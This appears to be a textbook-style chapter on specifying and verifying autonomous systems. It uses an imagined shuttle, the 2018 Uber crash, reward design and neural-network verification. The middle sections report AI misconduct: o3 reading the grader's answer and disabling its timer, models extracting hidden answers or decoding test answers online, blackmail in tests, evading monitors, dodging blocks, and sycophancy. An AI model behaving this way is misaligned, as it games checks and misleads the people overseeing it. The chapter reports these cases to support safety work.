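Engineers can write the 2-metre rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measured quantities that change over time. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced it in 2004. For journeys in which nobody steps out too close, the rule becomes:

G[0,T] (v > 0.1 → d ≥ 2)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | "At every moment" (from "globally") |
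| [0,T] | From the start of the journey to its end, T seconds later |
| v | The shuttle's speed in metres per second |
| → | "If the left side is true, then the right side must be true" |
| d | The distance in metres from the shuttle's front to the nearest person in its path |

The duty to move needs one more operator, F, which means "at some moment" (from "finally"). With r standing for "free to go", it becomes:

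G[0,T−10] (G[0,10] r → F[0,10] v > 0.1)

The inner brackets give times in seconds from the moment being checked. The formula means that if the shuttle is free to go throughout the next 10 seconds, it must move at some point during them.

The logic gives a margin as well as a verdict. The margin of d ≥ 2 at a single moment is d − 2, so a positive number means that the shuttle had room to spare and a negative one means that it came too close. To get the margin of a G statement, engineers take the smallest value over the whole period. For an F statement they take the largest, because one good moment is enough. Here is a log of the shuttle stopping for someone:

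| Speed (m/s) | Distance d (m) | d − 2 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 9 | 7 |
| 5.2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

The smallest value is 0.6, so the shuttle passed with 0.6 metres to spare. If the same test leaves only 0.1 metres after a software update, the shuttle still passes, but the engineers get a warning that they would not get from a pass-or-fail result.

The margin can drop even when nothing dangerous happens. Suppose the person walks up to the parked shuttle until they are 0.4 metres away. For an "if A, then B" statement, the margin is the larger of B's margin and the amount by which A is false. B's margin is −1.6, but the speed is 0.1 below the threshold, so the result is 0.1. The shuttle still passes, as it should, but its margin has dropped from 0.6 to 0.1, and the new figure is in metres per second instead of metres. Engineers can avoid this by rescaling the quantities,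 or by reporting the distance margin only while the shuttle moves.

The source of d matters even more. If engineers take it from the shuttle's own perception system, and that system misses the person, the log will show an empty road and a large margin. During tests, somebody has to measure the distance independently of that system.

### Plain, restricted and formal language

People need no training to read plain language, so a passenger or a lawyer can object to a requirement written in it. But plain language leaves gaps, which readers later fill in different ways. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) studied programs that a language model wrote from plain-language descriptions of drone missions such as surveys. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, only 17 of 50 first attempts succeeded in simulation. When automated checks sent failed programs back for up to three rewrites,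 44 of 50 succeeded. A program could run without errors and still leave part of a search area uncovered. Some failures were probably ordinary coding mistakes, so the figures don't show how many the wording caused.

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets users write requirements in a restricted form of English by filling in a template with fields for the system's mode, the condition, the component, the word "shall", the timing and the response. For the shuttle, one might write "whenever person_in_path Shuttle shall within 0.5 seconds satisfy full_braking". FRET translates such sentences into temporal logic. It also provides a simulator and explanations in words and diagrams because, as *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) notes, requirements about time have many subtleties of meaning. "Upon" triggers a requirement once, when the condition becomes true, while "whenever" applies it for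 as long as the condition lasts. With "upon", the shuttle might brake for a person and then release the brakes while the person is still in front of it.

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) lists 20 requirements for the debris-removal robot mentioned earlier, in both plain English and FRET's language. The two top-level requirements are that the spacecraft shall grasp the target and draw it closer, and that the spacecraft shall not collide with the target. The rest concern parts of the system, such as the camera and the gripper.

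Translating the requirements into formal language exposed some errors and left others in place. The plain version requires the software to generate "several" candidate grasping points, but the formal version only requires the list's length to be at least zero, so an empty list satisfies it. Another plain requirement sets a minimum offset of 1 cm from the nozzle's edge, while its formal version sets the offset to exactly 1. The requirement to capture the target at the best grasping point became "if captured, then at that point", so a gripper that never grasps anything complies, although the top-level requirement to grasp the target rules out such a gripper.

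A formal requirement can also contain the wrong number. The gripper was required to apply 180 newtons, and it did so in simulation. On the physical testbed, software monitors built from the requirements reported violations because 180 newtons was the gripper's maximum force, which it could not always reach. The engineers changed the requirement to a range of 100 to 180 newtons. They also widened the range for how far the arm pulls the target. That distance is in metres in the list of requirements but in centimetres in the discussion, and the formal version doesn't show which is correct because it omits units.

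Translating 146 plain-language requirements for a robot that helps people dress took Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (*Plenty to FRET About*, 2026) 10 weeks, including about 10 hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. The result was 117 distinct requirements, because some of the originals described the same behaviour. "Timely" became 5 ticks of the system's clock in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. "High accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. These figures came from the expert's laboratory experience. Testers can check 0.9, but it permits one miss in ten, which can be far from what a street requires, as the shuttle's budget shows. Chakraborty and colleagues did not record how many ambiguities they found, so nobody can weigh the benefit against the 10 weeks.

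*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes a specification that grew instead of shrinking. The 14 plain requirements for an aircraft engine controller became 42 after the team questioned the engineers and read the test cases. The team's industrial partners said FRET helped them see their own system from different perspectives. The team also ran into limits of FRET's language, which cannot express "for every sensor".

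Full formal logic removes that restriction and lets engineers try to prove that the system meets a requirement. Writing it requires specialists, and most of the people the system affects can't read it.

| Form | Main cost | Errors it helps expose | Errors it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | Disputes over meaning later on | Wrong aims and forgotten people | Vague words, unclear timing |
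| Restricted language (FRET) | Weeks of work with experts | Vague words, unclear timing, duplicates | Wrong numbers, missing units |
| Full formal logic | Specialists, and few readers | Contradictions, and gaps in rules about "every" item | Wrong numbers, and misunderstandings that no lay reader can spot |

A sensible compromise is to pair every formal requirement with a plain-language sentence. Engineers can use restricted language where timing matters and save full logic for the few requirements they intend to prove.

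### Words that resist definition

A formula can contain the word "pedestrian" without anyone having defined it. Most people would include a child on a scooter and somebody lying in the road, and exclude a shop dummy, but no list of measurements separates the two groups. "Reasonable" is harder to define because it depends on the circumstances, and courts often decide what was reasonable after the event. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left as soon as they can but not to "cut in". Drivers learn what counts as cutting in through practice.

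Engineers can work around a word like "pedestrian" by writing a guide for the people who label the training images, with rulings on the awkward cases, so that examples replace the definition. They can also choose a broader category that is easier to measure. If the shuttle must stop for any object in its path taller than 30 cm, it doesn't have to decide whether the object is a person. But it will also stop for wheelie bins and may not stop for someone lying flat, so the planners still need the narrower requirement for that case.

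Engineers usually replace "reasonable" with a number and record who chose it. The shuttle's designers might assume that pedestrians move at up to 3 m/s. A sprinting child is faster, and the designers should say so in the specification. If no number is suitable, a panel can judge recorded journeys against written guidance.

### The missing requirement in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crossing. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier and tracked her until the impact.

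According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalkers. The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", and predicted their movements partly from goals typical of each class. It could assign a pedestrian near a crossing the goal of crossing the road, but it assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian elsewhere. It could predict that such a person would cross only from their observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It treated "other" objects as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the record of where that object had been.

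| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
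| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it lost the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road, so it did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

By then, avoiding her required harder braking than the 7 m/s² that the design allowed. In such cases the software delayed braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over, without alerting the operator during that second. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because the design reserved maximum braking for collisions it could still prevent. Even without the delay, full braking would have come too late, because the design let braking increase by only 5 m/s² each second and would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

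Uber knew that pedestrians crossed the road outside crosswalks but had not turned that knowledge into a software requirement. Its training prepared operators for jaywalkers, operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the design, as the probable cause. It found that her phone had distracted her and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid possible radar interference.

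Uber later changed the software so that it could account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, keep an object's history when it reclassified the object, and brake fully even when that would only soften an impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. This result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash it already knew about.

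### Reviewing a specification

A reviewer can look for conflicts by applying all the rules to one place on the route. The earlier plan to pass the hedge at 7 m/s, for instance, leaves only 0.4 metres between the stopped shuttle and a person who comes into view 10 metres ahead, when the rules require 2 metres. To stop within 8 metres, the shuttle has to slow to about 6.2 m/s. FRET can check whether any system could satisfy a set of requirements at once, but it would find this conflict only if somebody had entered the facts about the hedge.

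A reviewer can find missing cases by combining conditions in a table. For the shuttle, a person may be on a crossing, elsewhere on the road or on the pavement. The perception system may label them a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else, or its label may keep changing. The shuttle may or may not still be able to stop. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 rows, and each one needs a required behaviour. A similar table for Uber's car would have included a person who was away from a crossing and whose label kept changing.

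A reviewer can find trivial ways to comply with a specification by imagining a system that does as little as possible and still passes. For example, a shuttle that rolls forward a few centimetres every 10 seconds meets a requirement to move. The planners can rule this out by requiring the shuttle to complete 95% of its loops within 15 minutes.

A reviewer can check for untestable wording by asking the author to describe a recorded journey that would break the requirement. Nobody can do that for "respond appropriately". The reviewer can also ask two people to judge separately whether the shuttle complied in the same five recordings. If they disagree, the author needs to rewrite the requirement before anyone builds to it.

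## Objectives set by rewards, graders and instructions

Training can produce behaviour that a reviewer would have to be inventive to think of, such as a shuttle satisfying its duty to move by rolling forward a few centimetres every 10 seconds. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a learned component to improve the component's score. Any behaviour that raises the score becomes more likely, including behaviour the designers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. The scoring rule is therefore the effective specification for a trained system, whatever the designers wrote in the requirements.

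The scoring rule for the shuttle's perception component is a loss function, a formula for how far the component's outputs are from the labels people gave the training images. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shape beside the hedge is a person. If the penalty is 1 point for a missed person and 1 point for a false alarm, reporting nothing adds 0.1 points on average and reporting a person adds 0.9, so the component learns to report nothing. If the penalty for a miss is raised to 1,000 points, reporting nothing adds 100 on average, and the component learns to report anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a person. The engineer who picks these two penalties decides how cautious the shuttle will be, perhaps without the planners knowing.

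A component can also score well by using the wrong clue. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, describes models trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models learned to recognise scans from hospitals with a lot of pneumonia, and did much worse on scans from unfamiliar places.

AI systems that take actions often learn by reinforcement learning. Their reward may come from a formula, people's ratings, or an automatic grader, which is a program or another AI model that scores the result. Developers of language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, also give the models written instructions. These instructions influence a model only as far as its training has made it follow them.

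### A reward for the shuttle

Suppose the engineers train the shuttle's decision logic by reinforcement learning instead of writing it by hand. They give it 1 point per kilometre, because the shuttle exists to carry people, and subtract 10 for each hard brake, because passengers fall. Training then selects one of two policies, or ways of driving.

| | Policy A: brakes for doubtful objects | Policy B: ignores doubtful objects |
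|---|---|---|
| Distance | 100 km (+100) | 100 km (+100) |
| Hard brakes | 4 (−40) | 1 (−10) |
| Near misses | 0 | 1 (no penalty) |
| Score | 60 | 90 |

Training favours policy B. The engineers never decided that near misses were acceptable, but leaving them out of the reward had the same effect as setting their penalty to zero. For training to stop favouring B, the penalty for a near miss must exceed 90 − 60 = 30 points. If the shuttle records only one near miss in four, the average deduction is a quarter of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 120 points.

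Even a penalty of 120 may be too small if near misses are counted using the shuttle's own perception. The shuttle may record none of the near misses that policy B causes, and then a penalty of any size would have no effect. As with the 2-metre rule, the engineers have to measure near misses independently of the shuttle's perception.

The penalty for hard braking can also lead to the wrong behavior. On a busy day, policy A might brake hard 12 times in 100 km and score −20. A shuttle that stays parked scores 0, so with enough busy days in the training data, the highest-scoring policy is to stay in the depot every day.

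### From boats to software agents

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when a system scores well on the measured objective through behaviour its designers did not want. *Specification gaming*, by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020), collects about 60 examples. In one, engineers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In a boat-racing game, the boat earned points for hitting green blocks along the track, so it went round in circles hitting the same ones. In another example, people judged from video whether a system had grasped an object, and the system learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to have a grip.

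Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better learning algorithm can produce worse results, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. Correct specification therefore becomes more important as algorithms improve.

The system steering the boat had no information about the purpose of a race. Language models can describe what their users want and still do something else, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents. METR, which tests what AI models can do, asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and planned to compare the program's answer with a known correct one. o3's program searched the grading software for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that timed the work. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

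METR found such attempts in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. A likely reason for the higher rate is that o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, although those tasks may also be harder. METR had also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

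By the following year, cheating was making measurements of AI models less reliable. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same supporting software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

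| How METR treats the cheating runs | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The 71-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the runs left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR also thinks the wording of its tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat, so the rate doesn't depend only on the model. OpenAI had to approve the published summary, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

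Reward hacking during training may also make a model behave worse elsewhere. Rogero reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in November 2025 that learning to reward hack made a model much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research.

### When instructions and the grader conflict

The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to cheat. METR tried this on one of the tasks where o3 often cheated. It tested versions of the prompt that each added a different sentence or two, and ran each version 20 times. Rogero's overview reproduces the results.

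| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

With 20 runs each, differences of this size could be chance, so they don't show that asking for the intended method backfires. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. METR suggests that its tasks are more like those used to train models to get high scores than those used to train them to follow instructions.

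*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, provides more direct evidence. The researchers took versions of o3 saved at several points in a training run, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents say that graders reward one style of code and users want another, and the other copy's documents swap these preferences. If the model follows users, each copy writes in the style its documents say users want. If it writes for the grader, each copy favors the style its documents say graders reward, and the size of the difference between the copies shows how strongly the model writes for the grader.

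The gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small. The effect extended to honesty in a test where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then needed the tool to finish the job. What its documents claimed graders reward heavily influenced whether the late version kept its promise, but made little difference for the early version.

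These versions never reached the public, and safety training might have reduced the effect. Still, the method seems to measure something real. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had separately trained a model to reward hack. That model's average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

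OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

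An invented example shows how an extra signal can do that. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for how much users like it, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If only quality counts, the frank answer wins 8 to 5. If liking makes up 40% of the reward, the frank answer gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6. The flattering answer now gets the higher reward, although nobody told the model to give quality less priority.

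Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, including some about behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none of them flagged sycophancy explicitly. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its launch process did not test for it. It chose to launch the model based on the users' reactions, despite the testers' unease.

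The user trial was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. It largely measured whether people liked an answer at the time, which the new reward signal also recorded, so a model that had learned to please people would pass. The testers applied a different standard, but OpenAI overruled them.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

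OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and list known limitations when it announces an update. These were still plans when OpenAI announced them, a week after the launch. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help, but long-term satisfaction is also a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and people can be satisfied for years with a model that flatters them.

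### Auditing and repairing the grader

Engineers can audit a grader by giving it pairs of results that differ in one respect and comparing the scores. For the shuttle, they could score two recorded journeys that are alike except for a near miss. The original reward would give both the same score, so the engineers would quickly find that it lacks a penalty for near misses.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar investigation, after the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate nearly 80 times that of other responses. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures, and found that the reward for nerdiness tended to be higher for answers with the creatures in 76.2% of the data sets it checked. OpenAI had applied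 this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. An audit of a reward therefore also has to check behaviour in settings where the reward wasn't applied.

Once engineers find a fault in a grader, they can change the grader or penalise the model for exploiting the fault. METR prefers changing the grader. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also favours cheating that the monitor misses, and METR cites experiments in which models under strong pressure from such penalties learned to evade the monitor. But when engineers close one loophole, the model may look for another. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get round the block.

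A stranger remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed. The model then learns to exploit graders as a way of following instructions, which seems to do less damage to its behaviour elsewhere. Rogero counts this among the more successful mitigations but notes that it has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works.

### Held-out measures and independent signals

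A measure is held out if it plays no part in training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments, each with a performance score that is separate from the reward and hidden from the agent. If the reward rises while the hidden score falls, the agent has found a loophole. The shuttle's engineers could use a street camera to measure how close the shuttle comes to people, and never feed the result into the reward.

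A held-out measure loses much of its value once developers train on the same kind of case. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs in one of Anthropic's tests, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero. Anthropic warns that training directly on such scenarios can suppress the behaviour there without improving it in others. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed any sign of misbehaviour that severe. Models can also find the answers to a held-out test. According to Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 twice worked out which published test it was taking and decoded the answers online, and it tried and failed 16 other times.

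Using several signals helps if they fail on different cases. METR searched one set of runs for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. The first method found three cases and the second found four, with two in common, for a total of five. If the methods miss cases independently, the likely total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, so both would have missed one. Numbers this small don't prove much, but either method alone would have undercounted the cheating.

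### Published behaviour specifications

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. Anthropic publishes a similar document for Claude, called a constitution. Both are specifications in the ordinary sense, but developers have to train a model to follow them, for example by having graders score its answers against the document. Requirements that the graders overlook have little effect on the model's behavior.

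OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic update. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests for them. The document was still useful because it made the update a failure to meet the specification instead of a matter of taste, and outsiders could cite the passage. It would have been more useful if somebody had checked before the launch that every rule had a test.

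### Whether every proxy fails

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Applied to training, it suggests that every proxy will fail if a system optimises it hard enough, and that repairing proxies one at a time is therefore futile.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong. DeepMind's AlphaGo program astonished human experts with a move against the champion Lee Sedol, and it was simply a good move. AlphaGo's objective was to win at Go, which was also what its designers wanted, so it had no mismatch to exploit. Cheating also may not always increase with ability. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, each with one family of models as an exception, and another in which they cheated less. But most objectives are less clearly defined than winning at Go, and Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets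 harder as models advance.

Developers can try to revise a proxy faster than it fails. OpenAI did this reasonably well with sycophancy, because users noticed within days and the old model was still available. It did worse with the goblins. It first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 but removed the faulty reward only after launching GPT-5.4 the following March. GPT-5.5 had already started training before OpenAI found the cause. The goblins were harmless, but a subtle fault in a more important behavior could spread between models in the same way.

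Revision also starts with the failures that people can see. METR says it might become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one person's impression, from experience, that models barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, despite favourable reports from their developers. This is what one would expect if nobody could grade such work properly during training.

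So the reply is convincing when failures show up quickly and do little harm in the meantime. Pedestrian strikes do serious harm and are too rare to reveal a flaw quickly. Suppose a flaw in the shuttle's reward doubles them from two a year to four across the fleet of fifty. A fleet without the flaw has about a 14% chance of four or more strikes in a year, so a count of four would not establish that the reward is flawed. Near misses are a better guide because they are more common. If there are 50 for every strike, they would rise from about 8 a month to about 17, and the engineers could be fairly sure of the change within two months. If the shuttle records only one near miss in four, the engineers will need about four times as long.

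## Verifying the system by analysis and proof

A rise in near misses reveals a flaw only once the shuttle is driving among people. Engineers can find some flaws earlier by examining the design and the code. These methods can cover inputs that nobody has tried. For example, a proof that the decision logic outputs a stop command for every object list with a person in the path also covers lists that no test will produce.

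The weakness of a proof is that it often concerns something simpler than the vehicle. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that engineers can't prove anything about many complex systems directly, so they test the system or prove something about a model of it.

### What each method can conclude

| Method | What it can conclude | Part of the shuttle it suits | What it assumes |
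|---|---|---|---|
| Review and traceability | Readers found no mismatch between requirements, design and code | Everything that people wrote | The readers are careful and understand the design |
| Static analysis | The code is free of certain kinds of error | Brake controller, data-processing code | The tool treats the language and the computer correctly |
| Model checking | No sequence of events in the model breaks a rule | Decision logic | The model matches the code |
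| Theorem proving | A rule follows from stated premises, even for infinitely many cases | Braking calculations, small critical programs | The premises are true |
| Neural-network verification | No input in a stated region gives a forbidden output | Small learned controllers | Somebody can describe the region and the output in numbers |
| Closed-loop reachability | The vehicle can't reach a forbidden state within a stated time | A learned controller together with the vehicle's motion | The equations of motion and the starting range are right |

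Traceability means linking every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code to a requirement. Tracing code back to requirements exposes code that serves no requirement, such as a switch an engineer added to disable braking on the test bench.

In static analysis, a tool examines code without running it. Suppose the brake controller stores speed in millimetres per second as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The shuttle's top speed of 8,000 fits, but the braking formula squares the speed, and 64,000,000 doesn't fit, so the controller would brake according to a meaningless number. A static analyser can flag this before the shuttle moves. These tools work best on conventional languages. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) describes the fifteenth edition of an annual competition for verifiers. Much machine-learning software is written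 in Python, and Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) reported in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that formally based static analysis wasn't available for Python. They recommended that organisations without suitable tools consider rewriting safety-critical Python code in a language they can verify.

A model checker explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. Suppose the model of the shuttle's decision logic has four modes (driving, braking, stopped, waiting), doors that are open or shut, a person who is reported or not, a supervisor's stop order that is active or not, and a countdown from 5 to 0. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 192 states. If the logic had no countdown, the checker would quickly find the fault from the hazard analysis, in which a person bends down and disappears from the object list, and the shuttle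 moves off. It would print that sequence of events, so the engineers could see what to fix. Each additional person the model tracks doubles the number of states, so a model that tracks ten people separately has 98,304.

Model checking suits decisions made by explicit rules. Farrell and colleagues describe a case study of Care-O-bot, a robot assistant in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Researchers checked the high-level rules that control its movement, speech and lights, and also supported the verification of behaviours that users add themselves.

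Engineers can write a proof and have a theorem prover check each step. They could prove that the shuttle stops within 12 metres at any speed up to 8 m/s, with any reaction time up to 0.5 seconds and braking of at least 4 m/s². The proof would cover infinitely many combinations of these values, which no test campaign could, but it wouldn't show that worn brakes still deliver 4 m/s².

Theorem provers are poorly suited to learned components. Daggitt (2026), a verification researcher, notes in slides that merely writing down a neural network in an interactive prover can crash it. This is why there are specialised tools for verifying neural networks.

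### Bounding a small network by hand

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Here is a tiny network with inputs x1 and x2:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- y = h1 + h2 − 1

Suppose x1 can range from 0.9 to 1.1 and x2 from −0.1 to 0.1, and the engineers want to prove that y is always at least 0.7.

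The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest value through each step. The lowest possible x1 − x2 is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the highest is 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. Both are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and h1 lies in [0.8, 1.2]. The same reasoning gives [0.8, 1.2] for h2, so y = h1 + h2 − 1 lies in [0.6, 1.4], and the proof fails because 0.6 is below 0.7.

Yet y never gets as low as 0.6. That would require both h1 and h2 to be 0.8, but h1 reaches 0.8 only when x2 is 0.1, and h2 only when x2 is −0.1. The intervals don't reflect that both formulas contain the same x2.

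A symbolic method keeps the formulas, so the x2 terms can cancel. Both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, which gives y = (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) − 1 = 2x1 − 1. The method therefore finds the true range of y, [0.8, 1.2], and the property holds.

Engineers can also make the failed interval proof succeed by splitting the range of x2 in half and doing the calculation once for each half. If x2 is between 0 and 0.1, h1 lies in [0.8, 1.1] and h2 in [0.9, 1.2], so y is at least 0.7. The other half gives the same bound, with the intervals for h1 and h2 swapped.

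A verification method is sound if every property it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property of the kind it handles. Plain intervals are sound but incomplete. They did not keep enough information to prove "y is at least 0.7", so an engineer who stopped there would not know whether the property was false or the method too crude.

When a property is false, a complete method finds a counterexample. For example, the property "y is at least 0.9" fails at x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0, where y is 0.8. Anyone can check this by running the network once. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, so a bug in the verifier matters more for such claims.

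### Why the cost grows

Both ReLUs in the example always received positive numbers. If x1 ranged from 0 to 0.2 instead, x1 − x2 would range from −0.1 to 0.3. The first ReLU would then output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so the simple cancellation would no longer apply to every input.

The verifier can treat the two cases separately, but two such neurons can produce four combinations, ten can produce 1,024, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on the approach. Many combinations are impossible, but determining which ones also takes work.

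Alternatively, the verifier can enclose the ReLU between straight lines. For inputs from −0.1 to 0.3, the upper line rises from 0 to 0.3. At an input of zero, this line gives 0.075, while the ReLU gives 0. The error is small for one neuron, but it passes into the next layer, which adds its own errors. In a deep network, the final bounds may be too loose to prove anything.

The strongest tools combine the two. They start with bounds that are quick to compute and split the problem only where those bounds are too loose, a method called branch and bound. They may split neurons, as above, or the input ranges. Halving every input range of a network with 5 inputs makes 32 smaller problems. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so halving every range would make 2^3,072 problems, far too many to solve.

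### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The field became well known through its work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small networks, each with only five inputs, to choose turn advice from the positions and speeds of two aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that could handle these networks, which were about ten times larger than earlier methods could manage. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that Reluplex solves the linear parts of the network first and deals with the ReLUs only when necessary, so it can often ignore many of them.

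Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons. Some of the original checks took days and some never finished. In the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, three verifiers settled all 186 checks with a limit of about two minutes per check. They proved the property in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

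*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on 13 tools and 24 main sets of problems. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), covered 7 tools and 16 main sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

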